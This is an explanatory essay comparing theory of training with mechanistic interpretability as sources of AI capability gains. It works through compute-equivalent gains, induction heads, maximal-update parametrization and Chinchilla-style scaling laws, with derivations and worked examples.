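# Theory of training and knowledge of trained circuits as sources of AI capability gains

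## Two kinds of understanding and how a capability gain is credited to one

Modern AI systems are neural networks, mathematical functions whose behavior depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train a network by choosing a procedure that adjusts the weights automatically and running it over a large body of data. The result is a system that can translate, write code or answer questions.

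Researchers can try to understand such a system by studying its training or the finished network. The first approach produces theory of training, which is derived or measured knowledge of how the training process behaves when its settings, size or data change. In the second, mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to identify what a trained network has learned. They look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, and circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Both approaches could lead to better AI systems as well as better explanations, but they seem to have done so unequally. Comparing them requires care about what counts as a gain and what deserves credit for it.

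### What developers set and what training produces

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) characterizes a deep learning system by its architecture, dataset, task and learning rule. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because it is small enough to study in detail, and interpretability researchers have done so for years.

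Its architecture is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of 768 numbers. Twelve layers then revise these lists one after another. Each layer has twelve attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network that processes each token's list separately. The model then assigns a probability to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens that could come next. It has about 124 million weights.

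The data are web pages, and the task is to predict the next token. The loss measures how badly the model does this. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. The loss on a single token is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and 3.0 if it gave it a probability of one in twenty.

That leaves the learning rule. In its simplest form it is

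$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate. The gradient $\nabla L$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each update moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. The rule that turns gradients into updates is the optimizer, and the ones in actual use, such as AdamW or Muon, are more elaborate than this formula. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that someone chooses before training starts. So are the batch size (how much data goes into each update), the width and depth of the network, and the scale of the random weights it starts from.

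Training GPT-2 small changes only the values of its 124 million weights. Those values implement features and circuits that no one specified, and these produce everything the model can do. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers only need to design the training process, and that they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Yet anyone with the model can record every weight, gradient and activation (the intermediate numbers the network computes as it runs). As Simon and colleagues argue, the obstacle to understanding the mechanisms is complexity.

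### What each kind of researcher would measure

A theorist of training usually studies a family of models like GPT-2 small rather than a single copy. The theorist trains them at different widths and on different amounts of data, and records how the final loss depends on size and compute, which learning rate works best at each width, and how far the weights and activations move in each update.

Some of the regularities that turn up are surprisingly tidy. One concerns sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its most steeply curved direction. In plain gradient descent over a full dataset, sharpness tends to climb during training until it reaches about $2/\eta$ and then to hover there, so a learning rate of 0.01 gives a plateau near 200. It is easy to see where the number comes from. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature $\lambda$, one update multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1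 - \eta\lambda$. Once $\lambda$ passes $2/\eta$ that factor drops below $-1$, and every step overshoots by more than the last. In real networks the valley is not a perfect parabola, and the oscillations push the weights back toward flatter ground before training blows up. Another regularity is a rule for trading settings against each other. If one doubles both the learning rate and the batch size, simple gradient descent follows nearly the same path in half as many steps. (For adaptive optimizers, the family to which AdamW belongs, theory suggests that the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size instead.)

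Circuit researchers study how a single trained copy of the model handles an English sentence, which none of this explains. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model gets such sentences right 79.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced the behavior to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes, including "name-mover" heads, which are responsible for the right answer, and "S-inhibition" heads, which suppress the wrong one, the subject's name.

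Sharkey and colleagues describe three steps in this kind of work: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. The test usually involves an intervention, such as switching off a head and checking whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. It takes less effort to use a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property off the activations, but a probe can show that information is present in a network without showing that the network uses it. Even careful interventions leave some things unexplained. Wang and colleagues checked whether their circuit was faithful to the model's behavior, complete, and free of unnecessary parts, and the results broadly supported their explanation but also exposed gaps in it.

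Simon and colleagues compare theory of training to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. The comparison is good up to a point. Theory of training makes quantitative predictions about aggregates but explains little about what any part of a network means. Mechanistic interpretability finds parts that mean something, but it remains mostly qualitative.

### Measuring a gain

A capability gain is better performance with the same resources, or the same performance with fewer. Gains are hard to compare because people report them in different units, such as points on a mathematics test or a reduction in loss. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes converting them all into training compute. A new method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to increase for the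 old method to perform as well as the new one.

An example with invented losses shows the procedure. A lab trains a model the size of GPT-2 small with its usual optimizer. It uses $2 \times 10^{18}$ arithmetic operations, roughly what 2.5 billion tokens require at this size, and reaches a loss of 3.30. With a new optimizer and the same compute, the loss is 3.20. The lab then uses a series of runs at different sizes to estimate that the old optimizer would have needed $4 \times 10^{18}$ operations to reach 3.20. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore $4/2 = 2$. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a gain of 2 as reaching the same loss with half the compute. Much of the unit's appeal is that it makes clear the importance of a 0.10 drop in loss, which looks small until it is expressed as a halved compute bill.

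The definition assumes that the lab trained both models as well as it could for the money. If the lab chose a bad learning rate for the old optimizer, part of the apparent gain comes only from correcting that mistake.

A gain also applies only to the benchmark used to measure it. Davidson and colleagues cite Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. Its compute-equivalent gain on those tests is therefore above 20, but no one would expect it to match a model trained with 20 times the compute at everything else.

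The factor can also change with scale, in which case the size of a gain has to be stated for a particular scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the gain as a function $f(C)$ instead of a single number, such that the new method with compute $C/f(C)$ matches the old method with compute $C$. The paper compares transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that dominated language modeling before 2017. The transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy target loss and 29-fold at a harder one that took more compute to reach.

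### The historical claim

In their 2023 post *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked whether people in their field should publish interpretability findings at all, given that the findings might speed up AI capabilities more than they helped safety. They wrote that most capability advances had come from a mix of high-level insights and trial and error, and that work on interpreting concrete networks had been "counterfactually responsible for very few capability gains".

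They allowed for two exceptions, both papers whose authors confirmed that research on a particular circuit had been a core motivation. They also distinguished several ways in which interpretability could help. It might yield an improvement directly, inspire one, or give developers tools that let them iterate faster. They knew of no direct improvement. They did not conclude from the scarcity of examples that interpretability could not lead to capability gains, since they expected it to become more useful for capabilities as it became more useful for safety.

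This is the judgment of two well-informed people who offered no systematic count, but later statements from within the field mostly agree. Sharkey and colleagues, who include many of the best-known interpretability researchers and have no motive to belittle their own field, wrote in 2025 that developers still generally train, evaluate and debug modern AI systems without relying on an understanding of their internal workings.

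Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, thinks the reputation is unfair and says one could make a very long list of improvements that interpretability has led to. The first example is an image classifier from 2013 that Zeiler and Fergus improved with the help of a method for visualizing what a network responds to. But Potts defines interpretability broadly enough to include informal study of how networks learn and behave. That definition would also cover a good deal of the theory of training, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as interpretability.

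Theory of training has no clear record to compare with this. Simon and colleagues, who advocate for it, concede that people still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little role in daily practice. They can point to exceptions, including scaling laws (fitted formulas that predict loss from size, data or compute), rules for carrying hyperparameters from small models to large ones, and some optimizers. The main alternative explanation for a capability gain is therefore trial and error.

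### Four tests for a claim of credit

Understanding can be credited with a capability gain only if it came before the gain. Engineers built steam engines before there was a thermodynamics to explain them, and deep learning has many similar cases. Researchers noticed in GPT-2, and far more strikingly in GPT-3, that a language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt, an ability called in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) later proposed that much of this ability comes from induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that what followed it then will follow again. Even if this is entirely right, the discovery could be credited only with something people built later, because training had already produced in-context learning.

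Establishing whether the gain would have come anyway is harder. An acknowledgment in a paper's introduction is weak evidence, because an idea can inspire a method without being necessary to it. Better evidence is whether another group reached the same method in a different way, and how long a blind search would have taken. Often the gain would have come anyway, but later or with more resources. For example, trying ten learning rates on a full-sized model takes ten full training runs. A rule that supplies a good value from small runs saves most of that compute, even though the full search would also have succeeded. It is also possible that neither kind of understanding produced the gain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of what people have measured as progress in algorithms may come from better training data.

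Another question is whether the gain survived at larger scale, since many ideas that work on a small model lose their benefit on a large one. In a comment on *Interpretability externalities case study*, a forum post about one of the credited papers, Chan wrote that authors had credited interpretability with advances before, but that Chan knew of none that had contributed to state-of-the-art models or persisted with scaling.

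Small experiments can also underrate a change. For *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Josephson and colleagues tested several well-known changes on a GPT-2-style model with about 165 million parameters. Three of them together gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5, while changes they had classed as useful mainly at scale did nothing for the small model or made it worse. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, looked unimpressive on the small models of 2019 but later became standard in several large ones. Gains can also be smaller when changes are combined. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains of the changes they studied and got 21.7, but the changes together delivered only 7.9. A method that greatly improves a plain baseline may add much less to a recipe that already includes the other improvements.

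The remaining test asks whether the knowledge was about the training process or about a trained network, and here the boundary is blurred. Induction heads show why. The researchers who discovered them did so by analyzing the weights of tiny finished models with two layers. That method became too hard for larger models, so Olsson and colleagues watched training instead. They saved snapshots of models as they learned and found that induction heads form during a brief period early on, just when in-context learning improves sharply and a bump appears in the loss curve. When they altered the architecture so that the bump came at a different time, the heads and the ability moved with it. (The causal evidence is strong for small models that consist only of attention. For large ones it is mainly correlational.)

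*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes the same event in a simpler setting, where a small transformer stays at 50% accuracy, which is chance, and then jumps to 99.99% as the circuit forms. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) developed a theory of how training produces this circuit. They proved that the training of a simplified transformer stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights, and found in experiments that three of those dimensions account for the head's appearance. The time until the head appears grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context makes it take about four times as long.

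Scaling laws blur the line differently, because they are curves fitted to the results of many training runs and hardly amount to a theory. Simon and colleagues say that no one knows why loss follows a power law, and that no framework can reliably predict the exponents in advance. Scaling laws still count as knowledge of the training process, because a developer can use a fitted curve to predict how a bigger run will turn out, without reference to what the network has learned inside.

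A practical way to decide borderline cases is to ask what the people who made the improvement needed to know. If they could have made it with only loss curves, gradients and weight statistics, the credit belongs to theory of training. It belongs to knowledge of circuits only if they had to know what some part of a trained network computes.

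## Maximal-update parametrization: tuning a small model and reusing the settings on a large one

Searching for good hyperparameters at full size takes too much compute for the largest models. An alternative is to find good settings on a small model and copy them to the large one. Under the usual conventions, the copied settings often fail because the best learning rate depends on the network's width, which is the length of the lists of numbers that pass between its layers (768 in GPT-2 small).

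Maximal-update parametrization, or muP, is a set of rules for changing the initial weights and learning rates as width grows, so that settings chosen on a narrow network keep working on a wide one. It came out of mathematical work on infinitely wide networks and is one of the clearest cases where the theory of training has changed practice. Researchers still dispute whether the theory correctly explains why muP works.

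### Why the best learning rate depends on width

*Tensor Programs V* (2022), the paper that turned muP into a tuning method, shows the problem on a small image classifier. The best learning rate changed by roughly a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192. When the widest network was trained at the best rate for the narrowest, the results were very bad or training failed entirely.

The cause is that random weights and training updates add up differently. Each unit in a hidden layer of width $n$ computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs:

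$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} W_{ij}\, x_j$$

Suppose the inputs have a typical size of 1. Before training, the weights are random, so the terms have random signs and mostly cancel. The sum grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. Developers therefore start the weights with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which gives $y_i$ a typical size of 1 at any width.

Updates do not cancel in this way. On a single training example, the gradient for the weight $W_{ij}$ is $g_i x_j$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $y_i$. Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW derives, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so every weight moves by about the learning rate $\eta$ however large or small its gradient. The first update is then roughly $-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,\mathrm{sign}(x_j)$, and the unit's output on the same example changes by

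$$\Delta y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Delta W_{ij}\, x_j \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\sum_{j=1}^{n} |x_j| \approx -\eta\, n\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$$

All $n$ terms have the same sign, so their sum grows in proportion to $n$. Keeping the change the same size at every width requires a learning rate proportional to $1/n$.

With a learning rate of 0.001, one step at width 256 changes each output by about 0.26, which is large but tolerable for an output of size 1. At width 4,096, the same learning rate changes each output by about 4.1, far more than the unit's previous output. Dividing the learning rate by 16 brings the change back to 0.26.

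Dividing the learning rate by 16 everywhere would make the embeddings learn 16 times more slowly. The embedding matrix turns each token into a list of numbers by looking up that token's entries, without summing over $n$ terms, so an update changes each number by about $\eta$ at any width. A single learning rate is therefore a compromise between layers that change too fast and layers that hardly change. In *Tensor Programs V*, a transformer of width 8,192 did worse with the best single learning rate than a muP transformer of the same width.

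### The full set of rules

The table gives the rules for a transformer trained with Adam, in the version from *Tensor Programs V* that is easiest to implement. Here $n$ is the width and $d$ is the size of one attention head.

| Quantity | Standard rule | muP rule | Change under muP from width 256 to 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings and biases: initial standard deviation | constant | constant | none |
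| Embeddings and biases: learning rate | constant | constant | none |
| Hidden matrices: initial standard deviation | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | 4 times smaller |
| Hidden matrices: learning rate | constant | $1/n$ | 16 times smaller |
| Output matrix: initial standard deviation | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | constant | none |
| Output matrix: learning rate | constant | constant | none |
| Multiplier on the output scores | none | $1/n$ | 16 times smaller |
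| Divisor of the attention scores | $\sqrt{d}$ | $d$ | 16 times larger if each head widens 16-fold |

The output matrix produces a score for each possible next token by summing over $n$ inputs, so its updates add up coherently too, and the multiplier of $1/n$ compensates. The attention rule follows from the same reasoning. A head decides where to look by multiplying two lists of length $d$, a query and a key, entry by entry and adding up the results. At the start of training the query and key are unrelated, so the sum grows as $\sqrt{d}$ and the standard divisor is right. Training makes them correlated, and then the sum grows as $d$. (GPT-3 and many other models widen by adding more heads of the same size, in which case this row changes nothing.)

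Suppose a developer tunes a model of width 256 and chooses a learning rate of 0.001 and an output multiplier of 2. At width 4,096, the learning rate stays at 0.001 for the embeddings and drops to 0.0000625 for the hidden matrices, and the output multiplier becomes 0.125. The developer does no further tuning.

Mistakes in implementing the rules are easy to make and to detect. *Tensor Programs V* recommends training for a few steps at several widths and plotting the average size of every activation. If any average grows or shrinks steadily with width, the implementation has a bug.

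### The limits of infinitely wide networks

The derivation above covers a single step, but the theory behind it covers whole training runs. The theory began as an attempt to find out what networks do as their width goes to infinity. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, considered every scaling rule in which each weight matrix has a multiplier $n^{-a}$ and an initial standard deviation $n^{-b}$, and the learning rate is proportional to $n^{-c}$. Each choice of exponents defines a rule. Activations or outputs grow without bound if the learning rate is too large for the width, and the function the network computes never changes if it is too small.

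Yang and Hu proved that every rule between these extremes leads to one of two outcomes. In a kernel limit, often called lazy training, the network's outputs change but its hidden activations stay essentially as they were at initialization. Training then amounts to fitting a simpler model with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, the neural tangent kernel. In a feature-learning limit the hidden activations change too. No rule in the family leads to both. ("Feature learning" here means only that hidden activations change by a non-negligible amount, whether or not a person could say what they represent.)

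A tiny network from *Tensor Programs V* is enough to show blow-up, lazy training and feature learning. It has one input $x$, $n$ hidden units and no nonlinearity, so its output is $f(x) = (V \cdot U)\,x$, where $U$ holds the weights into the hidden units and $V$ the weights out of them. One step of plain gradient descent adds $\eta_V \theta U$ to $V$ and $\eta_U \theta V$ to $U$, where $\theta$ is a number of moderate size that depends on the data. The new output is

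$$f(x) = \left(V\cdot U + \eta_V\theta\, U\cdot U + \eta_U\theta\, V\cdot V + \eta_V\eta_U\theta^2\, U\cdot V\right)x$$

Take $n = 4{,}096$. Under the standard rule the entries of $U$ have size 1 and those of $V$ have size $1/64$, so $U \cdot U$ is about 4,096. With both learning rates at 1, the factor multiplying $x$ jumps by about $4{,}096\,\theta$. Learning rates of $1/4{,}096$ bring that down to about $\theta$, but now each entry of $U$ moves by only about $\theta/262{,}144$, and the hidden layer has in effect stopped learning. Under muP the entries of $V$ start at size $1/4{,}096$, with $\eta_V = 1/4{,}096$ and $\eta_U = 4{,}096$. The factor then changes by about $2\theta$ and each entry of $U$ by about $\theta$. (Plain gradient descent needs different rates from Adam, so these do not match the table.)

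Yang and Hu showed that muP is the rule that lets every weight matrix change as much as possible without a blow-up, hence the name. They also computed the infinite-width limit exactly for two tasks, one of them Word2Vec, an early method for learning word representations. The infinitely wide muP network beat both the kernel limit and finite-width networks, which came closer to it as they got wider. Representations of American cities and states were essentially random in the kernel limit, but under muP the cities separated from the states.

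The proofs use a technique called Tensor Programs, which gave the series of papers its name. The theorist writes the training run as a sequence of matrix multiplications and simple functions applied entry by entry. In a very wide network, the entries of each activation vector behave almost like independent draws from one distribution, so the theorist can track that distribution instead of the individual entries. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends this analysis to adaptive optimizers such as Adam.

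Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, later reached the same rules with elementary linear algebra. They use the spectral norm of a matrix, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Their condition is that each weight matrix and each update to it should satisfy

$$\|W\| \sim \sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}}}, \qquad \|\Delta W\| \sim \sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}}}$$

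where $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of inputs and outputs. For a square hidden matrix, both norms should stay constant as the network widens. The random initial matrix in the earlier example satisfies this, with a spectral norm of about 2 at either width. The first Adam update does not, since its norm is about $\eta n$, or 0.26 at width 256 and 4.1 at width 4,096. The condition is the same for every optimizer, which makes it useful to people designing new ones, including those that, like Muon, treat a weight matrix as a whole.

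### Tuning a 6.7-billion-parameter model with a 40-million-parameter one

The largest test in *Tensor Programs V*, carried out with researchers at OpenAI, had as its target the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which has 32 blocks of width 4,096. The proxy, the small model used for tuning, had the same depth but a width of 256, which gave it about 40 million parameters, 168 times fewer. The researchers ran a random search over six settings, including the learning rate, the scale of the initial weights and several multipliers. They trained the proxy 467 times, 350 times on 4 billion tokens and 117 times on 16 billion. About a fifth of these runs diverged, and ruling out those bad settings at full size would have been very expensive.

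Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, and the target was to train on 300 billion tokens, so the search cost

$$\frac{40\times10^{6}\times\left(350\times 4\times10^{9} + 117\times 16\times10^{9}\right)}{6.7\times10^{9}\times 300\times10^{9}} \approx 0.065$$

of the final run, which the paper gives as 7%. The resulting model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a new run with GPT-3's original settings. It also performed about as well as the original 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most tests. Matching a model of twice the size on the same amount of data would be a compute-equivalent gain of about 2.

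That figure overstates muP's advantage because the runs differed in more than their use of muP. The researchers discovered afterwards that the new baseline run encoded token positions differently from the muP model. They also had to train the muP model at higher numerical precision, after it repeatedly diverged at the usual precision, and gave it a different learning-rate schedule. The schedule came from tuning the proxy, so it is arguably part of the method, but the other differences are not.

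A smaller experiment on German-to-English translation is more convincing because it gave both methods the same compute for tuning. The target model had 40 million parameters and the proxy had 4 million. The compute was enough to try 5 combinations of settings on the target or 64 on the proxy, and the researchers repeated the search 25 times. The median score on the BLEU scale of translation quality was 35.00 when they tuned the target directly and 35.33 when they tuned the proxy under muP. Copying settings from the proxy under the standard rules made training diverge.

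They also used one proxy model of 13 million parameters to tune both sizes of BERT, an earlier language model from Google. The search used as much compute as training the larger size once. It improved on published settings that the paper describes as well tuned, lowering the larger model's test loss from 1.731 to 1.683.

Settings also transfer from large models to small ones. In a separate project, a 6-billion-parameter model repeatedly became unstable partway through training. The researchers transferred its settings to a 100-million-parameter model and reproduced the instability there, where they could study it with less compute.

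Some settings do not transfer. *Tensor Programs V* excludes those that mainly prevent overfitting, such as dropout, because the right amount depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. The theory covers transfer across width only. The paper also tests transfer across batch size, sequence length and training time in experiments, where it mostly worked once the proxy model was above a minimum size.

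### Deeper networks and documented use

Depth needs separate treatment because each transformer block adds its output to a running total, so a deeper network sums more outputs. In *Tensor Programs V*, most settings still carried over from shallow to deep networks, but the best scale for the initial weights did not. Transfer across depth generally failed in an older transformer design that normalizes activations after each addition.

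Later researchers have looked for scaling rules that include depth. Dey and colleagues proposed one, CompleteP, for deep transformers in the 2025 paper *Don't Be Lazy*. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) proposes another, which fixes the average size of the updates per unit of depth and lets individual layers differ. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about whether settings transfer across depth at all. Its results for nGPT, a transformer variant, show that new architectures can need new rules. The learning rate did not transfer in the original nGPT design, but it transferred almost perfectly, with no loss of performance, after the researchers rescaled it.

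There is good public evidence that developers of open models use muP, but little evidence for the most capable models. *Train an LLM using maximal update parameterization with legacy params* describes how the chip company Cerebras tuned its Cerebras-GPT family. Cerebras tried 200 random combinations of settings on a 40-million-parameter proxy, training each on 600 million tokens. The whole search used about a twenty-seventh of the compute of the GPT-3 search.

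*Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists Falcon-H1, Cohere's Command A and several other models whose published recipes use variants of muP. It gives only hints for commercial models. Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest that it used muP, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites *Tensor Programs V*. However, *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard rules, with a single learning rate retuned at each model size, as still the dominant practice.

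### Disputes over why transfer works

*Tensor Programs V* points out that the theory leaves unclear why the best settings stop changing at a much smaller width than the loss does, although experiments show that they do. Transfer is useful only because of this difference. If a narrow network were already close to the infinite-width limit, its best settings would carry over to a wide one, but there would be no reason to train the wide one, since both would compute nearly the same function.

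Theorists have since made some progress. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves transfer for linear networks, which are much simpler than transformers. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis by Noci and colleagues, who found that the sharpness of the loss stays consistent across widths under μP. This fits the observation that sharpness limits how large a learning rate can be, but it doesn't explain why sharpness stays consistent.

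Haas and colleagues dispute a different part of the theory, its predictions about the standard rules. Infinite-width analysis predicts that a single learning rate must fall as $1/n$ to avoid a blow-up, and that the network then stops learning features. In practice, the best rate often falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it shrinks by a factor of 4 rather than 16 when width grows from 256 to 4,096, and the networks still learn features well.

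Haas and colleagues attribute this to the choice of loss. With a squared-error loss, the gradient at the output is the error itself, so when the output scores blow up, the gradients do too. Language models use cross-entropy, the negative log probability described earlier, whose gradient at the output is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. That difference can never exceed 1, however large the scores grow. They proved that, as a result, there is a range of learning rates at which the scores diverge but training stays stable. At the upper end of this range, where the rate falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, hidden layers keep learning at any width, although learning in the input layer fades as width grows.

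Their experiments, with simple networks up to width 16,384 and transformers up to 1.4 billion parameters, broadly match these predictions. The standard rules therefore seem to work much better than Yang and Hu's analysis implied, which probably explains why so many developers have managed without muP. Haas and colleagues still recommend muP's learning rates for scaling up, because the fading input layer and the diverging scores can make the best single rate hard to predict.

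Kosson and colleagues raise a deeper objection, to the derivation of the $1/n$ rule. The derivation assumed that updates line up with the inputs they act on. That is exactly true for one example, but their batches held 1,048,576 tokens, and each update is a sum of contributions from all of them. If the tokens' gradients are unrelated, the contributions from other tokens have random signs for any given token, and their combined size is roughly $\sqrt{B/n}$ times that of the token's own, where $B$ is the number of tokens. At width 4,096 this ratio is 16, so the random part far outweighs the token's own contribution. Early in training, the gradients of different tokens are similar and the assumption holds. Kosson and colleagues measured how well updates line up with activations in LLaMA-style language models and found that the dependence on width that muP relies on disappeared soon after the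 start of training.

The learning rate still transferred, which they attribute to weight decay, the practice of shrinking all weights slightly at every step. In the usual version of AdamW, each step multiplies the weights by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the decay coefficient. Over time this shrinkage balances the growth from updates, and the size of an update relative to the weights settles at a level proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. So when muP divides $\eta$ by 16 for the wide network, its relative updates become 4 times smaller than those in the narrow one. A variant called independent weight decay also multiplies $\lambda$ by 16, which keeps $\eta\lambda$ unchanged and makes the relative updates equal in the two networks.

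If muP's derivation held throughout training, the usual version should transfer better. Kosson and colleagues found that it transfers worse in models of up to a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. Several earlier groups found the same. The recipe that works gradually cancels muP's correction, so the correction affects only early training. Relative updates in the wide network start at a sixteenth of the size they would otherwise have and slowly catch up. This resembles warm-up, the standard practice of starting with a low learning rate and raising it. When the researchers replaced muP's scaling with a stronger, exponential warm-up, the learning rate transferred nearly as well. An ordinary linear warm-up was not enough, even when it lasted half the run.

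The two groups' evidence on alignment conflicts. Haas and colleagues found that alignment depended little on width, even after about 2,000 batches. They used the spectral norm and warned that the kind of norm Kosson and colleagues used can give misleading results as updates accumulate. They also measured the total change in the weights since initialization, whereas Kosson and colleagues measured individual updates, so both sets of measurements may be right. The finding about weight decay does not depend on resolving this conflict, because it rests on direct comparisons of training runs. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) likewise describes recent research as showing that transfer works mainly early in training unless developers adjust weight decay.

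muP is still reasonable advice, and Kosson and colleagues call it a perfectly valid and practical choice when combined with independent weight decay. But the original theory seems to explain the start of training much better than the rest, and its claim that muP is the only rule that permits transfer looks too strong. Everett and colleagues found in 2024 that standard initialization with a separate learning rate for each type of layer worked at least as well for transformers, although Haas and colleagues later found that transfer under that rule broke down on image data.

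### What kind of gain this is, and what deserves the credit

muP lets developers tune models with less compute and do fewer large runs with bad settings. *Tensor Programs V* notes that one can adjust the multipliers of a standard network and a muP network of the same width until the two train identically, so someone with enough compute to search for the right settings could get the same results without muP. The gain is therefore hard to express as a compute-equivalent gain, which assumes that developers tuned both models being compared well. For a very large model that developers would otherwise tune by guesswork, the benefit depends on how bad the guess would have been.

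The theory came before the practical gain. Yang and Hu derived muP in 2020 while studying infinitely wide networks, and *Tensor Programs V* describes its tuning method as the first major practical benefit of the series. Microsoft's announcement of the method, *µTransfer*, gives the same history.

Developers might have found muP without the theory, because trial and error had already produced parts of it. OpenAI lowered the learning rate as it scaled up GPT-3. Google trained its T5 models, from 220 million to 11 billion parameters, with one fixed set of hyperparameters, which may have worked because their optimizer happened to scale updates more like muP does. The translation toolkit fairseq already contained muP's treatment of the embeddings. A strong enough warm-up might have delivered much of the rest. But each type of weight needs its own exponents, and testing any combination of them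 means training networks at several widths, so finding the full set by trial and error would have taken a lot of time and compute. The theory probably brought the gain forward by some years and made it more systematic.

The gain held at 6.7 billion parameters in the original test, which had the flaws already described, and developers of several larger models have since relied on the method. But the most careful comparisons stop at about a billion parameters, and they show that long runs also need the right form of weight decay.

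Deriving or applying muP requires only knowledge about training, specifically the typical sizes of weights, gradients and activations and how they grow with width. It does not require knowing what any unit or attention head in the trained network computes.

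## Scaling laws: choosing model size and data for a given budget

muP helps developers set a large model's learning rates once they have decided how large it will be. Scaling laws help with that earlier decision. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more, and a formula fitted to many small runs can indicate which split gives the lowest loss. The first influential formula of this kind recommended too little data, and developers followed it for about two years.

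### The formula and the best split

The standard version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. At DeepMind, they trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters (another name for weights), on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final losses with

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

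where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the penalties for a finite model and for finite data.

Training compute is approximately $C = 6ND$ operations, where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. For each token, making the prediction takes about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition, and computing the gradients takes about four more.

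With the budget fixed, $D = C/(6N)$, and the loss depends on $N$ alone:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

so at the best split, a model 1% larger would lower the loss by as much as 1% more data would. Solving for $N$ and $D$ gives

$$N_{\text{opt}} = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D_{\text{opt}} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

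If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, the optimal model size and amount of data both grow as the square root of compute. With 100 times as much compute, the optimal model is 10 times as large and is trained on 10 times as much data.

Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the exponent on compute in two ways without the formula. First, they found which model had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. Second, they trained models of many sizes on each of nine fixed compute budgets and found the best size for each. These methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.49 for model size, respectively, while the formula gave 0.46.

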